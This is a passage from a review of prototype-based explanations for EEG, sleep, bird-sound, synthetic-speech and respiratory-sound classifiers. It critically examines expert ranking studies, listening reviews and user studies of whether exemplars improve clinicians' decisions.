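The same weights give the expected preference between any two matches. An expert would prefer ProtoEEG-kNN's match to Deep kNN's 58% of the time, since 0.462 / (0.462 + 0.333) is 0.58. The expert would prefer it to EEG-ProtoPNet's exemplar 86% of the time and to a random EEG with the right label 78% of the time. So even with the best model, an expert would prefer the random EEG in more than one case in five. The random EEG would be preferred to EEG-ProtoPNet's exemplar 62% of the time.

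These figures assume that the odds of a neurologist preferring one candidate EEG to another don't depend on which others are on the screen. This may not hold exactly, because two nearly identical EEGs could split the first-place rankings that either would have received alone.

Tang and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, refitting the model to many random resamples of the data. The intervals don't overlap, so the order of the four is fairly secure for these experts and these EEGs. Generalising from five experts to others is harder, as it was with the ECG reviewers. Tang and colleagues give neither each expert's results nor a measure of how far the five agreed.

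### What a ranking can and can't measure

Ranking avoids the problems of a 1-to-5 scale and collects information quickly, since each ranking of four EEGs gives six pairwise comparisons. The random candidate makes the results much easier to interpret. Without it, EEG-ProtoPNet would have come third of three, and readers would not have known that its exemplars were worse than a random choice.

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if all the candidates are poor. One peer reviewer of Tang and colleagues' paper called the winning score of 47.4% "still quite low", which treats it as an approval rate. The rankings would look the same whether the experts found all four matches in a set acceptable or none of them. The experts could also mark the point in each ranking below which they would reject every candidate, which would be equivalent to a "neither" option.

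The study also tested only each model's closest match, whereas ProtoEEG-kNN averages the labels of its ten closest matches. Neurologists may find the other nine less convincing, and those nine contribute 90% of the prediction.

### Why the exemplars lost to random EEGs

EEG-ProtoPNet's accuracy was only 0.91 percentage points below ProtoEEG-kNN's, a difference of about 18 of the 1,937 test EEGs. It was three percentage points more accurate than Deep kNN, but the experts ranked Deep kNN's match first seven times as often as EEG-ProtoPNet's. A developer choosing between these models by accuracy alone could easily have picked the one with the worst exemplars.

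ProtoEEG-kNN's matches sometimes lose to a random EEG, possibly because the network learned its similarity measure for classification, which doesn't require close matches. This can't explain the gap between EEG-ProtoPNet and ProtoEEG-kNN. ProtoEEG-kNN is the same network with its last two layers replaced, so both models use the same encoder and measure similarity the same way.

The main difference between the two models is the set of EEGs they can choose from. Tang and colleagues don't give the size of EEG-ProtoPNet's bank, but ProtoEEGNet had only 36 prototypes for EEGs with at least six votes. A bank of that size may often contain nothing close to the patient's EEG. The two methods that search the whole training set together received 84.4% of the first-place rankings, which fits this explanation.

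The bank's small size still doesn't explain why the exemplars lost to random EEGs, so something else must have made them worse. If the bank held ordinary examples of IEDs, one picked at random would match about as well as a random EEG from the training set, and the most similar one should match better.

Tang and colleagues used the reference's true label to choose the random EEG, an advantage the models didn't have when finding their matches. EEG-ProtoPNet's output followed the share of expert votes poorly (R² = 0.207), so some of its closest prototypes may have been EEGs in which few experts saw an IED, which would be poor matches for a clear spike. Deep kNN also lacked the label and still did far better, but its output followed the votes more closely (R² = 0.341).

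The diversity loss, which here applies to frequency content as well as embeddings, may also have contributed by favouring unusual EEGs, whereas a random EEG usually shows one of the common forms. If the network cited the same unusual exemplar for many of the 100 references, the experts would have marked it down each time.

Tang and colleagues could check most of this with data they already have. They could count how many different exemplars EEG-ProtoPNet cited and how many votes each received, then repeat the comparison using only exemplars with the right label. To test the effect of bank size, they could ask experts to rank the closest matches from banks of 100, 1,000 and 12,411 EEGs, all chosen with the same encoder.

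In their reply to reviewers, Tang and colleagues suggest shrinking the set of exemplars by clustering similar EEGs or removing extra samples from the same patient. They warn that this might make the matches worse, but nobody has yet measured the effect. The result would matter to a hospital that wants to review every exemplar in advance.

### The clinical features that nobody ranked

The range, variance and frequency comparisons and the channel weights make ProtoEEG-kNN's reasoning look more like a neurologist's, but the model classifies just as well without them.

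| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 81.15% | 0.876 | 0.529 |
| Without channel weights | 80.74% | 0.878 | 0.536 |
| Without the three features | 80.91% | 0.878 | 0.538 |
| Without either | 81.09% | 0.885 | 0.531 |

Removing both additions slightly raised the AUROC. Tang and colleagues argue that this is good news because the additions make the model easier to interpret with almost no loss of accuracy. That argument depends on the additions improving the matches.

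Tang and colleagues say that they produce "much closer matches", but their evidence is a set of pictures showing a few EEGs beside the closest matches from the complete model and the three reduced versions. The differences may be real, but a few selected examples can't show how often they occur.

The experts never saw matches from the reduced versions. Their ranking can't isolate the effect of the additions either, because Deep kNN lacks them but was also trained differently from ProtoEEG-kNN. When a reviewer pointed out that the three features hadn't been tested individually, Tang and colleagues replied that the features hardly affect accuracy and that testing each one in the user study would have cost too much.

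A smaller test would answer the main question, whether the additions help experts at all, before anyone tests them separately. The experts could compare the complete model's match with the match from the version without either addition, skipping any EEG for which the two models choose the same one. This needs one extra candidate.

Whatever their effect on the ranking, the additions let anyone split the final similarity score into contributions from each channel and each of the four comparisons. A neurologist can see, for example, how much of a match came from the channels over the left temple, which wasn't possible with ProtoEEGNet's score.

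The results also come from a single dataset, and Tang and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the model on other groups of patients. The model could be less accurate and find worse matches at a hospital whose patients have forms of IED that are rare in the training data.

### Sleep staging

Researchers have also built prototype networks for sleep staging, another EEG task. A technician labels each 30-second stretch of a night's recording as awake, REM sleep or one of three non-REM stages (N1 to N3). The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) scoring manual defines the stages partly by recognisable waveforms, so experts should be able to judge the exemplars. *SLEEPER* (Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) combined deep learning with prototypes based on experts' rules.

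*WaveSleepNet* (Pei and Luo, 2024) compares short pieces of a single EEG channel with learned prototypes. It uses the highest similarity, which shows whether a waveform occurs at all, and the average, which reflects how much of the recording the waveform fills. Both matter in sleep staging because a single burst of a certain rhythm can indicate N2, while N3 requires slow delta waves for more than 20% of the time.

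Sleep experts inspected the three training segments closest to each prototype, and Pei and Luo then named the prototypes after known waveforms, such as delta waves and eye blinks. This is some evidence that the segments look familiar to experts. But Pei and Luo don't report how many experts took part, whether they agreed, or whether they rejected any segments. Experts who have to name a waveform will also usually choose the closest name, even for a poor example.

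The names also don't fully describe what the prototypes respond to. The network identifies N1 mainly through the prototype named "alpha waves", although the AASM manual associates alpha waves with being awake and defines N1 by slower waves. Pei and Luo explain that these slower waves partly match the alpha prototype. In one of their datasets, the network recognised only 47% of N1 stretches.

In *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition*, Gagliardi, García Ciudad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on more than 10,000 recordings of brain, eye and muscle activity. With only 15 prototypes, it performed about as well as a conventional network. To show what a prototype represents, they generally prefer an artificial recording to the closest real one. They make this recording by starting from random noise or a real recording and adjusting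 it until its embedding is as close as possible to the prototype.

The researchers' "plausibility" score measures the statistical distance between the artificial recordings and real ones. No clinician is involved, so the score can't show whether the recordings make sense to an expert. The researchers themselves compared the rules their software generated for each prototype with the AASM manual and found close agreement.

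Neither group reports that sleep experts rated or ranked the exemplars. A ranking like the one for IEDs would also work here, with a random 30-second stretch from the same stage among the candidates. In N3, the exemplars might not rank much higher than the random stretch, because slow waves dominate most N3 recordings.

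## Inspecting and listening to audio exemplars

An expert can play an audio exemplar as well as look at it, which should make sound the easiest of the three signals to review. But the developers of prototype audio classifiers have mostly inspected the exemplars themselves, and none of the main systems comes with a formal listening test. Research on explaining audio models has concentrated on other methods. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) reports that most of these methods still highlight parts of a spectrogram or waveform, or rank numerical features.

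### Original clip, cut-out or reconstruction

When two birds sing at once, their energy adds and each cell of the spectrogram contains the total, whereas a car in a photograph hides part of the tree behind it. A listener can usually tell the birds apart if they sing at different pitches, but if they share a pitch, the louder bird masks the other. A call 20 decibels weaker raises the level in a shared cell by only about 0.04 decibels, so highlighting part of the spectrogram cannot isolate the weaker call.

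The simplest way to present an exemplar is to play the whole training clip. The listener hears the context but has to guess which sound produced the match. A cut-out avoids this problem by playing only the highlighted stretch of time and filtering out frequencies outside the highlighted band. But a quarter-second excerpt may be too short to recognise, and filtering changes how it sounds. For example, wind noise filtered to a narrow band takes on a pitch and can sound like a faint whistle.

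Software can also rebuild a sound from its spectrogram, although some of the necessary information is missing. A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency at each moment but not the phase, which is how far each wave is through its cycle. Different waveforms can therefore have nearly the same spectrogram, and *APEX* (Kawa, Howil and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason audio explanations are hard to evaluate. Many classifiers also use a mel spectrogram, which merges neighbouring frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing. Heinrich and colleagues merge 1,025 frequencies into 256 bands, and nothing can fully undo the merging.

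The Griffin-Lim algorithm estimates the missing phase in a loop:

1. Guess the phases, often at random, and combine them with the known strengths to make a waveform.
2. Compute the strengths and phases of that waveform.
3. Keep the new phases, put the known strengths back, and make the next waveform.

After enough rounds, the waveform's spectrogram comes close to the target, but the audio often sounds metallic or blurred. This is a particular problem for synthetic speech. In the data Negroni and colleagues used, Griffin-Lim is itself one of the synthesis methods that the classifier must recognise. An engineer who rebuilt another synthesiser's exemplar this way would hear Griffin-Lim artefacts on top of the ones she was trying to judge.

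Heinrich and colleagues suggest using Griffin-Lim so ornithologists can listen to prototypes. However, their exemplars are real training clips, so the software could filter the original waveform, which still has its phase. Reconstructing the audio is necessary only when a prototype doesn't correspond to an actual recording.

The original clip can also contain sounds that the network never received. In *Prototype Learning for Interpretable Respiratory Sound Analysis*, Ren, Nguyen and Nejdl (2021) reduce breath recordings from up to 44,100 samples per second to 4,000 and keep only frequencies between 100 and 1,800 hertz before classifying them. A doctor who played the original might rely on sounds outside that range, so she should hear the filtered version.

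| Playback | What it is good for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | Hearing the context and any other sounds in the recording | The listener judges a sound that didn't produce the match |
| Cut-out | Identifying the sound in the highlighted region | It is too short, or filtering makes noise sound like a tone |
| Reconstruction | Hearing a prototype that has no recording | The listener judges artefacts of the algorithm |

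For a real exemplar, playing the cut-out right after the original is probably best, because the listener can then place the short sound in context.

### Five prototypes for each of 9,734 species

To build AudioProtoPNet, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained ConvNeXt, a network designed for images, on BirdSet, a collection of more than 6,800 hours of recordings from 9,734 bird species. They then froze the network, removed its final layer, and trained only the prototypes and their weights. The prototypes therefore describe embeddings that an ordinary classifier had already learned.

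Each prototype is the size of one cell in the embedding grid. For a five-second clip, a standard ConvNeXt produces a grid of about 8 frequency bands by 19 time steps, so a cell covers about a quarter of a second. As with ProtoECGNet's highlighted windows, signal from outside the cell can affect the score, so a cut-out of the cell may omit signal that contributed to it.

With five prototypes, the logit for a species is

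logit = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅, with every w at least 0

Training starts with b at −2 and every weight at 1, so a clip that resembles none of the prototypes initially gets a probability of 12%. One perfect match raises it to 27%, and five raise it to 95%. Training then adjusts b and the weights.

A match can only raise a species' score, so a robin's song can't lower the score for a grosbeak. This suits recordings with several birds, but when two species have similar calls, one bird can raise the scores of both.

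Heinrich and colleagues tested the model on seven collections of field recordings and compared it with Perch, then the leading bird-sound classifier. In the table, cmAP measures how well a model ranks recordings of a species above recordings without it, averaged over species. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first choice is a species heard in the recording.

| Model | AUROC | cmAP | Top-1 accuracy |
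|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt with an ordinary final layer | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Perch | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The advantage over Perch didn't hold everywhere. Perch's first choice was right more often on the recordings from Hawaii (0.57 against 0.49) and from Colombia and Costa Rica (0.66 against 0.52).

AudioProtoPNet beat ConvNeXt although both use the same embeddings. One likely reason is that ConvNeXt's final layer works from an average over the whole clip, while a prototype can score highly by matching a single cell. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) supports this explanation with tests on 13 audio datasets, and warns that louder sounds can overshadow quieter events when a network compresses a clip into one embedding. It uses prototypes to improve accuracy, without tying them to particular classes or presenting them as examples.

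### What the bird prototypes turned out to be

To find out what the prototypes had learned, Heinrich and colleagues examined two bird species from the Sierra Nevada in California. For each prototype, they looked at the spectrograms of the five most similar training clips from that region and compared them with a published description of the birds' calls.

| Prototype | Mountain Chickadee | Yellow-rumped Warbler |
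|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of three vocalisations | The most common call |
| 2 | Whistled song | No description |
| 3 | First part of the "chick-a-dee" call | Mostly background noise |
| 4 | Second part of the "chick-a-dee" call | Song |
| 5 | Gurgle song | The same song again |
| Missing | Alarm and contact calls | Flight and alarm calls |

Seven of the ten prototypes match a recognisable vocalisation, although two of the seven are duplicates. The noise prototype is more worrying than an ordinary poor example. Its weight can't be negative, so unless training has reduced it to zero, background noise adds to the warbler's score.

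The model will probably miss the calls that no prototype represents. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few of these calls, and suggest labelling call types separately. They also point out that AudioProtoPNet does not let experts remove a bad prototype or choose a better one.

Heinrich and colleagues searched for the closest matches among clips of every species in the region, which exposed problems that a search within one species would have missed. One of the five clips closest to the warbler's first prototype is labeled Wilson's Warbler, a species with a very similar call. Another is labeled Brown Creeper, which has no such call, so the label may be wrong or incomplete.

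In another case, the closest clip to a Black-headed Grosbeak prototype is labeled Warbling Vireo, but a grosbeak is calling in the background. A reviewer who read only the label would reject this exemplar, but might well accept it after listening to the clip.

No ornithologist formally rated the prototypes. Heinrich and colleagues chose the Sierra Nevada partly because the literature describes its birds well enough for people with little ornithological expertise to check the prototypes. Their inspection is candid and useful, but it covers only two of 9,734 species and can't show how often an expert would accept a match.

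### Hiding the highlighted sound

A cut-out is informative only if the highlighted region affected the prediction. Kawa and colleagues tested this for APEX, a method that adds exemplars to an audio classifier after training. APEX transforms the embedding so that each number in it responds, as far as possible, to one kind of sound. It also adjusts the final layer to cancel the change, so the predictions stay exactly the same. Its exemplars are the training clips that produce the highest values of the numbers that contributed most to the prediction.

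The classifier was run on each spectrogram with the highlighted region hidden, then with random regions of equal size hidden instead. The figures below are top-1 accuracy on recordings from the Sierra Nevada, where the classifier scored 0.71 with nothing hidden.

| Hidden region | Random | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| A small square | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| A short time, at all frequencies | 0.70 | 0.62 |
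| One frequency band, for the whole clip | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| A short time and a frequency band | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The highlighted regions clearly mattered to the classifier, especially the frequency bands. But a random band may contain no birdsong, so hiding it would do little harm to the classifier's performance, whatever it relied on. Hiding an equally loud region would have been a stricter comparison.

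The result was much weaker for distinguishing real speech from synthetic speech. The average error rate was 1.8% with nothing hidden, 3.4% with the highlighted band hidden, and 3.1% with a random band hidden. When squares or short times were hidden, the rate was 1.9% for both highlighted and random regions. These figures don't support Kawa and colleagues' description of the effect as pronounced. The evidence may be spread throughout the clip, in which case a short cut-out would contain little of it.

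They also describe APEX's explanations as clearer than AudioProtoPNet's, based on their own visual inspection of a Mountain Chickadee recording. No listeners compared the two methods' explanations. AudioProtoPNet had the higher AUROC on all eight of their test sets.

### Tracing synthetic speech to its source

For audio engineers, the trace that a speech synthesiser leaves in its output is the equivalent of a bird's call. Negroni and colleagues trained their classifier on English speech from 44 families of synthesiser. They trimmed the silence at both ends of each clip so that the classifier couldn't use the length of the silence as a clue. The best version was 99.65% accurate, compared with 99.06% for the same network without prototypes.

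They then located the main prototype of each family on the spectrogram. For 38 of the 44 families (86.36%), it was centred above 3,000 hertz. Engineers would expect this, because earlier research found that synthesis artefacts concentrate at high frequencies. Researchers have linked these artefacts to the vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform.

The location is only approximate, because the network's grid has three rows and "above 3,000 hertz" means the top one. If the prototypes had been assigned to rows at random, about 15 families would have been in the top row, so 38 is still a clear pattern. But a cell in the top row can also depend on lower frequencies, so a match displayed above 3,000 hertz could be based partly on the pitch of the voice.

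That possibility matters because the classifier did badly on other languages. The English column below covers only the synthesiser families also available in the other language, and both columns are averages over languages.

| Families tested | English | Other languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.71% | 60.50% | 39.21 points |
| Without four single-speaker families | 99.63% | 89.07% | 10.56 points |

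The four families are Glow-TTS, VITS and two versions of Tacotron 2. All their English training clips came from systems built on LJSpeech, a collection of recordings of one woman reading aloud. The classifier could have recognised her voice, narrowed the choice to these four, and then used finer differences to tell them apart. This would work in English but fail when the same kinds of synthesiser produced Polish or German speech in other voices.

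Negroni and colleagues conclude that much of the drop comes from the lack of different speakers. The improvement after removing the four families fits that explanation, but removing them also meant leaving out four languages that had no other families. Voice may not be the only cause, since recordings of one speaker usually share a microphone and a room. Even without the four families, the drop ranged from 3 points for Portuguese to 43 for Russian.

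Exemplars could have revealed the gap in the training data. With six prototypes for each of 44 families, an engineer could play all 264 four-second clips in about 18 minutes. She would hear the same woman in all 24 clips from the four families. She would be less likely to notice this if the clips were cut-outs containing only frequencies above 3,000 hertz, because these contain mostly the hiss of consonants and little of the pitch that helps identify a speaker. Negroni and colleagues report where the exemplars lie on the spectrogram, but they do not report a listening review.

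Hearing one voice repeatedly still wouldn't prove that the classifier relied on it. Every training clip from those families has that voice, so clips chosen at random from them would have raised the same suspicion. To test this, the engineer would have to change the voice, keep the synthesiser the same, and check whether the classifier's output changed.

Exemplars may be more informative when a clip comes from a synthesiser that is new to the classifier. The classifier rejects a clip as unknown if the best match from one family is only slightly better than the best match from any other. It correctly rejected 94.2% of clips from MiniCPM-o 2.6 but only 2.4% of clips from Veena. It attributed nearly all the Veena clips to a version of Orpheus, which is built on the same language model as Veena. Although the label was wrong, an Orpheus exemplar would have given an engineer a good clue to how Veena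 was built.

### Playing a sound that nobody recorded

Earlier, Zinemanas and colleagues (2021) tried to make the prototype itself audible. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification*, they adapted the decoder design of Li and colleagues to sound. Their network, APNet, classified city noises, musical instruments and spoken words about as accurately as conventional networks.

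The encoder keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, and the decoder needs that value's position in the block. A prototype has never passed through the encoder, so Zinemanas and colleagues decode it using the positions from the nearest training clip, then use Griffin-Lim to produce the audio. They listened to the results and found that the prototypes represented their classes, though some of the resemblance may have come from that training clip.

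APNet also learns a weight for each frequency in each prototype. For a siren, the weights follow the energy of the sound. For a jackhammer, they favour high frequencies although most of the energy is at low ones, probably because idling engines and air conditioners rumble too. A listener would notice the rumble first and might think it explained the match.

Several instrument prototypes were nearly identical, so the software automatically removed one from each close pair. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 68.2% after this pruning and further training, and the training may account for part of the gain. Zinemanas and colleagues also built a web application in which engineers can edit the model by hand, which they suggest as a way to find and fix faults.

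APNet is less suited to general background sound. *Acoustic Scene Classification with Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, a Tampere University thesis, tested it on recordings of urban scenes. Accuracy and interpretability were both significantly worse than in the original experiments, which mostly used foreground sounds. Adding prototypes had little effect on accuracy but a significant effect on how interpretable the predictions were.

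In *A Model You Can Hear*, Loiseau, Bouvier and colleagues (2022) object that APNet's final layer mixes all the similarities together, which obscures what each prototype contributes. Their model has one prototype per class, a single spectrum that a user can play as a steady sound. Small networks adjust each prototype's loudness and pitch and filter its low and high frequencies to match each moment of a new recording. The model chooses the class whose adjusted prototype is closest to the recording.

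Loiseau and colleagues' model identified 33 instruments with 99.3% accuracy and 128 speakers with 99.9%, compared with 95.3% and 97.8% for APNet. When they trained the instrument prototypes only to imitate recordings, accuracy on the validation clips was 55.1%. Adding a classification loss to separate the classes raised it to 98.9% but also raised the imitation error from 2.1 to 2.5. So the spectrum that best distinguishes a clarinet from other instruments isn't necessarily the one that sounds most like a clarinet.

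The adjustments could also make a poor match sound convincing. When Loiseau and colleagues trained the model on instrument sounds without using labels, adding the filters improved the imitations but reduced accuracy from 37.6% to 33.4%. They suspect that the filters gave each prototype too much freedom. A reviewer should therefore hear the prototype before and after adjustment. Loiseau and colleagues provide audio examples but report no test with listeners.

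### Crackles and wheezes

Doctors diagnose lung conditions by ear, so breath sounds seem ideal for playable exemplars. Ren and colleagues trained and tested prototype networks on 6,898 breaths from 126 people, keeping 2,756 of them for the final test. Each breath was labelled as normal, crackle, wheeze, or both crackle and wheeze. Crackles are short and explosive, while wheezes are continuous and often musical. The researchers displayed the spectrogram closest to each prototype and themselves compared it with these descriptions.

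Ren and colleagues' comparison shows how easily a reader can find the expected feature. They describe the normal exemplar as regular and the other three, including the wheeze exemplar, as irregular, but then cite the wheeze exemplar's regularity as evidence that it shows a wheeze. In the exemplar with both sounds, they found the musical quality hard to see. A doctor might have heard it, but they left reconstructing the audio to future work. They could have played the original recordings instead, since each exemplar came from a real one.

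The classifier was also too inaccurate for its exemplars to be reassuring, since even a perfect crackle exemplar is of little use if the classifier misses most breaths with crackles. The version with the best overall score classified 73.0% of normal breaths correctly but only 27.8% of abnormal ones, compared with 59.7% and 39.4% for the same network without prototypes.

### ProtoSSL on sound

Learning prototypes before labels improved the exemplars in the ECG study by Song and colleagues, but it had mixed effects on accuracy for sound. They trained ProtoSSL on AudioSet, a large collection of general recordings, and treated two excerpts from the same recording as a matching pair. The last column shows a version that learned its prototypes from AudioSet's labels.

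| Task | Trained from scratch | ProtoSSL, no further training | ProtoSSL, further training | AudioSet labels, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten city sounds | 75.6% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Four emotions in speech | 60.6% | 54.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The version that used AudioSet's labels did best on city sounds, probably because nine of the ten categories are also AudioSet labels. The network trained from scratch did best on emotions. ProtoSSL with further training did best at identifying 1,251 speakers, where the network trained from scratch scored 39.9% and the version with AudioSet labels scored 42.6%. Two excerpts from one recording often share a speaker, which may have helped, but they also share a room and a microphone.

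The medical students in the study judged only ECGs, so it is unknown whether listeners would prefer ProtoSSL's audio exemplars. The ECG result is weak evidence about audio because the network, training pairs and tasks are all different.

### Running a listening review

A listening review could follow the methods already tried on ECGs and EEGs. The listener first plays the original exemplar without its label or highlight and says what she hears. She then plays the highlighted part on its own and says which of those sounds it contains. Finally, she hears the new recording and judges the match. This order helps distinguish a wrong label from a misplaced highlight.

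The review also needs comparison clips. A random clip with the same label would show whether the model chooses better exemplars than chance, as it did in the EEG rankings. A random excerpt from the same exemplar would test the highlight. If listeners find the random excerpt just as convincing as the highlighted part, the highlight isn't helping them. All clips should play at similar loudness, because a louder one can seem clearer. Listeners should also be able to replay clips, since they can't hear two sounds side by side as they can view two spectrograms.

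Some differences between clips may be inaudible. Before judging exemplars of synthetic speech, engineers should try to identify the synthesisers from practice clips. If they can't, their rejection of a match is weak evidence against the classifier, because it may still be using a real artefact that they can't hear.

Listening to exemplars takes longer than looking at them. Playing the five closest clips for every AudioProtoPNet prototype once would take 338 hours. Playing only the clips for a nature reserve's 50 species would take about an hour and three-quarters, and a quick look at the spectrograms beforehand would show which prototypes are mostly noise.

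## Testing whether exemplars improve decisions

Experts' ratings and rankings can't show whether people make better decisions with exemplars than without them. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their 2022 preprint, came close to testing this for EEG. Eight people classified far more EEGs correctly with help from a prototype network, but the help included more than exemplars.

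### Six EEG patterns and 45 prototypes

The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, classifies 50-second EEG samples from intensive care, where nearly 40% of monitored patients have activity that resembles a seizure without clearly being one. Its six classes are seizures, four seizure-like patterns, and "other", which includes normal EEGs. The seizure-like patterns are periodic discharges, which have gaps between them, and rhythmic delta activity, in which slow waves follow each other without gaps. Each can be lateralized (mainly on one side of the head) or generalized (on both sides).

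Barnett and colleagues gave the network 45 prototypes, with five single-class prototypes for each of the six classes and one dual-class prototype for each of the 15 possible pairs. A single-class prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −1 for the others. A dual-class prototype starts with a weight of 1 for each of its two classes, so a close match raises both scores.

A match to a prototype shared by two classes can give a doctor information that the label alone doesn't. Lateralized periodic discharges are more harmful at two per second than at one, and the faster ones tend to match prototypes shared with the seizure class, so such a match is a reason to worry.

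Every exemplar has at least 20 expert votes. The encoder turns each ten-second segment of a 50-second sample into 255 numbers, then joins the five lists into an embedding of 1,275 numbers. The display shows only ten seconds of each trace, below a ten-minute spectrogram, so the reader can't see four-fifths of the waveforms used to compute the similarity score.

ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the conventional network that supplied its encoder. The 35,740 test samples come from only 761 patients, and when Barnett and colleagues resampled the test data by patient, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in just 77% of the resamples. They say its advantage holds whether they resample by sample or by patient, but it is safer to conclude that the prototypes didn't reduce accuracy.

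In Barnett and colleagues' embedding, an average of 71% of a sample's ten nearest neighbours shared its majority label, compared with 65% in SPaRCNet's. The figure was 87% for generalized periodic discharges but only 31% for seizures, which are rare in the data. The neighbours' distributions of expert votes matched the sample's only slightly better than in SPaRCNet (a cross-entropy of 1.53 against 1.55, where lower is better). There were about 47 test samples per patient, so some neighbours probably came from the same patient, which would make these figures better than they would be for a new patient.

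At a second hospital, ten experts labelled 1,500 samples from 327 patients. The average AUROC there was 0.85, even after Barnett and colleagues resampled the data to match the original mix of classes. They ran the user study only on samples from the first hospital.

### From 47% to 71%

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to the user study, and eight finished it. The participants included a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors with backgrounds in neurology, stroke and dermatology. None was an EEG expert, but all received basic training materials. Their lack of expertise suits the intended use, because many intensive care units have no neurologist available at night.

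Each participant classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. The order of the samples changed between sessions, and nobody received feedback. The six classes were equally common, and participants could also answer "no idea".

With help, the participants' average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. They recognised 65% of seizures, compared with 45% without help, and took an average of 32 seconds per decision instead of 25.

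Five participants worked without help first, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. Splitting Barnett and colleagues' individual results by the order of conditions gives a rough estimate of the effect of practice.

| First session | Participants | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 5 | 45.6% | 72.6% | 27.0 points |
| With help | 3 | 49.3% | 69.3% | 20.0 points |

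If practice adds the same amount to everyone's second session, it increases the gain in the top row and reduces the gain in the bottom row. Averaging the two rows cancels this effect and leaves a gain of 23.5 points. Practice therefore explains little of the improvement, although three people are too few for a precise estimate.

### How much the exemplars contributed

With help, participants saw the new EEG, one exemplar labelled with its class, and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class. They could ignore the exemplar and choose the class with the tallest bar.

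Participants could have achieved the whole improvement by copying some of the network's answers. Suppose the network classified 95% of these 100 samples correctly. If participants copied it on a random half of the samples and kept their unaided accuracy of 47% on the rest, they would average (95 + 47) / 2, or 71%. This is only an illustration, because Barnett and colleagues do not compare the participants' accuracy with the network's on the same samples.

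No group saw the predictions without the exemplars, so the study can't separate their effects. The participants also agreed with each other more often when they had help (62% of the time, up from 47%), but people who follow the same advice will agree more whether or not they look at the exemplars.

The choice of samples probably helped too. Barnett and colleagues chose samples on which the experts largely agreed, which gave them reliable answers to score against. These samples are likely to be easier for the network to classify than the ambiguous ones that the dual-class prototypes are meant for, so its advice may have been unusually good.

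The participants' comments give little evidence that the exemplars helped. Barnett and colleagues quote one participant who liked having the probabilities, one who wanted more varied exemplars, and one who wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". However, all seven survey respondents said they would recommend the system to people learning to read these patterns.

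In Duke University's announcement, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, Kingery (2024) overstates the result by saying the network almost doubled accuracy. Accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, an increase of about half. He also says that the participants did better than users of a similar black-box model in a previous study. This comparison can't show that the exemplars made the difference, because the readers and the samples may also have differed between the two studies.

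### Adding prototypes to a prediction

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the prediction from that of the prototypes, using ultrasound images instead of EEGs. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from 65 images of fetal heads. They first worked alone, then with the estimate from an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with the estimate, heat maps and matching parts of training images. At least 24 hours passed between stages.

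| What the clinicians saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days |
| Image, prediction and prototypes | 14.3 days |
| Network alone | 9.4 days |

Showing the prediction reduced the error by 7.8 days, and adding the prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues tested the second change as if different people had taken part in each stage. The participants' individual results allow a paired comparison, which gives a 95% interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The prototypes could therefore have helped noticeably or done slight harm. Every participant saw the prototypes last, so practice may also account for some of the improvement.

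Individual clinicians' results varied widely around the average. Two clinicians improved by 7.1 days when they saw the prototypes, while two others got worse by more than four days. Those who said the explanations helped tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

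Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far the clinicians moved towards the network's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

Adding prototypes to the predictions raised the clinicians' average weight of advice only from 0.65 to 0.71, a change that could be due to chance. A weight of 0.65 means that a clinician who starts at 200 days and sees an estimate of 220 settles on 213. With prototypes, the clinicians became slightly more confident in their answers, but they didn't report more trust in the network.

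These clinicians normally estimate fetal age by measuring the image rather than judging its appearance, so the results may not apply to neurologists reading EEGs. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study with a similar pattern, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps.

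For EEG, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a larger benefit from explanations, though not from exemplars. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible on the EEG. They worked without AI help, with unexplained predictions, and with predictions accompanied by saliency maps and confidence scores. Using the explained predictions to check finished work improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over unexplained predictions. The confidence scores may have contributed as much as the maps. The scorers mostly preferred to have the predictions from the start, which was faster.

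Recent ECG research has tested predictions without exemplars. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* describes MyoECG, a model for detecting heart muscle disease.

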